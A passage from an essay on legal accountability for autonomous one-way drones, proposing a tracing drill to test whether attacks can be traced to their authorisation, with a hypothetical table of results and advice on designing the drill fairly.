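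Britain has argued that accountability might even improve, because the automatic records that autonomous weapons would need could give investigators better evidence. This is plausible for a drone that returns. For weapons that don't, Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that would prevent a state from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with the law, and that states shouldn't deploy it. How many weapons this rules out depends on what they mean by tracing. From ground records alone, an army can trace the imagined drone to its commander, but it can't trace the choice of the truck. If the law requires both, many one-way drones that search for targets wouldn't comply.

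### A drill for tracing attacks

An army can test its records before anyone dies by running a tracing drill. Drones make simulated attacks while the organisers jam links and confiscate some of the recorders to represent destroyed drones. A team that took no part then receives only the place and time of each attack. For each one, it has two days to identify the authorisation, the person who signed it, the software version and the state of the link. The organisers check the answers against a sealed list.

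Suppose the exercise includes 50 attacks, and the organisers confiscate half the recorders.

| Result | Recorder available | Recorder confiscated |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the right authorisation | 24 | 17 |
| Traced to the wrong authorisation | 0 | 3 |
| Not traced | 1 | 5 |

The success rate is 96% with a recorder and 68% without one, or 82% overall. The 68% figure is more relevant to one-way drones, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 25 attacks. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The three wrong answers are more worrying than the five missing ones, since in a real inquiry they could lead to the punishment of officers who had nothing to do with the attack.

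The organisers should include a few attacks that nobody authorised and a few logs that someone has altered. Otherwise, the team may learn to pick the authorisation closest in time and place, a shortcut that would often work in an exercise but sometimes fail disastrously in a war. They should also record how long each answer took and which missing item caused each failure. If most failures came from unrecorded software versions, the army could fix the problem with a form at the launch site, without redesigning the drone.

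Units that know about a drill will keep unusually tidy records for it. Inspectors could avoid this by choosing some real attacks at random, long after they happened, as Altmann proposes. An army could do the same with its own flights, including those on which it lost contact, and give the team only the records the unit kept at the time.
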